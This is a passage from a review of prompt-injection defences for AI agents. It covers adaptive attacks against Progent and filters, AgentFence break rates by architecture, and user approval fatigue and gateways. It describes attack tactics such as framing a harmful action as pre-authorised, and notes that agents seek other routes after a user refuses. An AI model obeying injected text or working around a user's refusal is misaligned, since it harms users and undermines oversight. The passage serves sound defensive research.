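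| SAMOS | People label each tool | Confidential and public data stay apart within a session | One case study, with no success rate | Not measured |

All these checks depend on the host labelling its sources correctly. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) found ways for untrusted text to gain a more trusted role in all 12 agent programs they studied.

### Attacks written for the defence

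AgentDojo's fixed attacks don't show how a defence would fare against an attacker who has studied it. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier research that broke twelve published defences by designing attacks for each, mostly with success rates above 90%. Those defences trained the model to resist injections or tried to detect them.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. In a coding test, Claude Opus 4.5 followed 4.7% of injections when the attacker had one attempt and 63.0% when the attacker had a hundred. Newer models do much better, but a rule that blocks payments to unlisted accounts will block them however many times the attacker tries.

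Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent by attacking its one weak point, the model that writes the rules. Their planted text presented the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already authorised. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, for both the agent and the rule writer, and ran the test three times. Progent lowered the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the attack aimed at the rule writer succeeded 2.6% of the time.

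This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the polite wording may also have made the agent itself less likely to obey, and the researchers, whose company builds similar security tools, tried only one kind of special attack. Progent also reduced the agent's usefulness much more than its developers reported. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. A stronger model might write better rules.

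*AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without any defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero, but it lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter on. Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more decisions to the agent. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent doing banking tasks, the success rate rose from 13.9% for fully specified requests to 66.7% for the most open-ended ones.

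Nobody has yet run a comparable test of CaMeL or FIDES with strong attacks written for each system on the best 2026 models.

### AgentFence: one model in eight architectures

*Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, compares eight agent architectures running the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, whereas most benchmarks compare models. An architecture includes how the agent plans, what it remembers, which tools it can use and how it delegates work. The researchers gave each architecture tasks based on 91 research questions and applied 14 kinds of attack over several turns of conversation. They counted a security break when the record showed, for example, that the agent had used a forbidden tool or accepted an outsider's text as an instruction.

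| Architecture | Average break rate |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 51% |
| CrewAI | 48% |
| BabyAGI | 45% |
| OpenDevin | 42% |
| Deep-Researcher | 39% |
| Open-Researcher | 36% |
| LlamaIndex | 34% |
| LangGraph | 29% |

AutoGPT's rate was about 76% higher than LangGraph's with the same model. Puppala and colleagues found more breaks in architectures that gave the agent more tools, let it retry more often, or separated planning and memory less clearly from tool permissions. The comparison therefore reflects permissions as well as software structure.

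The attacks that succeeded most often made the agent run up large bills (62%) or confused it about whose authority it was acting on (54%). Poisoned retrieval results succeeded 47% of the time and manipulation of the agent's plan 44%. Looser settings raised the success rate of code execution abuse from 22% to 49% and that of attacks through delegated work from 18% to 46%. The rates for poisoned retrieval and plan manipulation rose by less than 10 percentage points, so tightening those settings would probably do little against them. Removing the agent's lasting memory reduced both rates by up to 35%.

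The rates for individual attacks deserve some caution because the paper contradicts itself. It reports average break rates below 20% for direct and indirect prompt injection, but its table of vulnerabilities marks direct injection as succeeding at least 30% of the time on all eight architectures. The ranking of architectures is more credible, since the researchers found similar differences when they repeated part of the test with another model.

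### Approval and habit

CaMeL and Progent both rely on a person to settle doubtful cases. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is malicious. On average, the user will correctly click "Allow" for about 100 days before a malicious request arrives, and by then may have stopped reading the requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. These reports can't show how often approval prevents harm, because a refused request rarely leads to an incident report.

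Reviewers of code written by agents show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer line comments. Over the same period, approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects. Reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which of an agent's changes are safe. The study also covers finished code, which people can examine at leisure, whereas a permission request holds up the agent's work.

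*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some seem to watch the agent's overall direction instead of checking every step. This can catch an agent that has strayed from its task, but a theft that takes a single tool call may be over before anyone interrupts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof that the user wants future approvals to be automatic, because the user may only be tired or in a hurry. It also notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, so the user may have to refuse more than once.

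User approval is most useful when requests are rare and specific. A system that tracks where data came from can request approval only when there is a reason to, and can include that reason in the request. Instead of "Allow send_email?", it can show the user something to check, such as "This address came from the meeting notes and isn't in your contacts."

### Gateways

A company can also send all its agents' tool calls through one gateway. Its security staff can then write each rule once, and an employee who has turned on automatic approval can't override the rules. The NSA warns that established defences don't adequately cover agents that can call new tools while they run. A gateway can block every new tool until someone has reviewed it.

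But a gateway receives only the calls and their results. Narisetty and colleagues point out that it can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. If an agent reads a supplier's email and then makes a payment, the gateway can't determine whether the account number came from the user or the email. It can check the number against an approved list, or treat everything in the session as untrusted once the agent has read the email, which would also block legitimate payments. Tracking where the number came from requires labels from the host and the tools, as in Microsoft's proposal.

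A gateway that stores the credentials for every server is also a valuable target, as Drift's collection of tokens was. It can't control anything that bypasses it: a malicious local server can do harm without receiving a tool call, and an agent that can run commands may be able to reach a service directly. Ntousakis therefore proposes using each tool's labels to configure a sandbox as well, so that a tool that adds numbers, for example, would have no access to files or the network.
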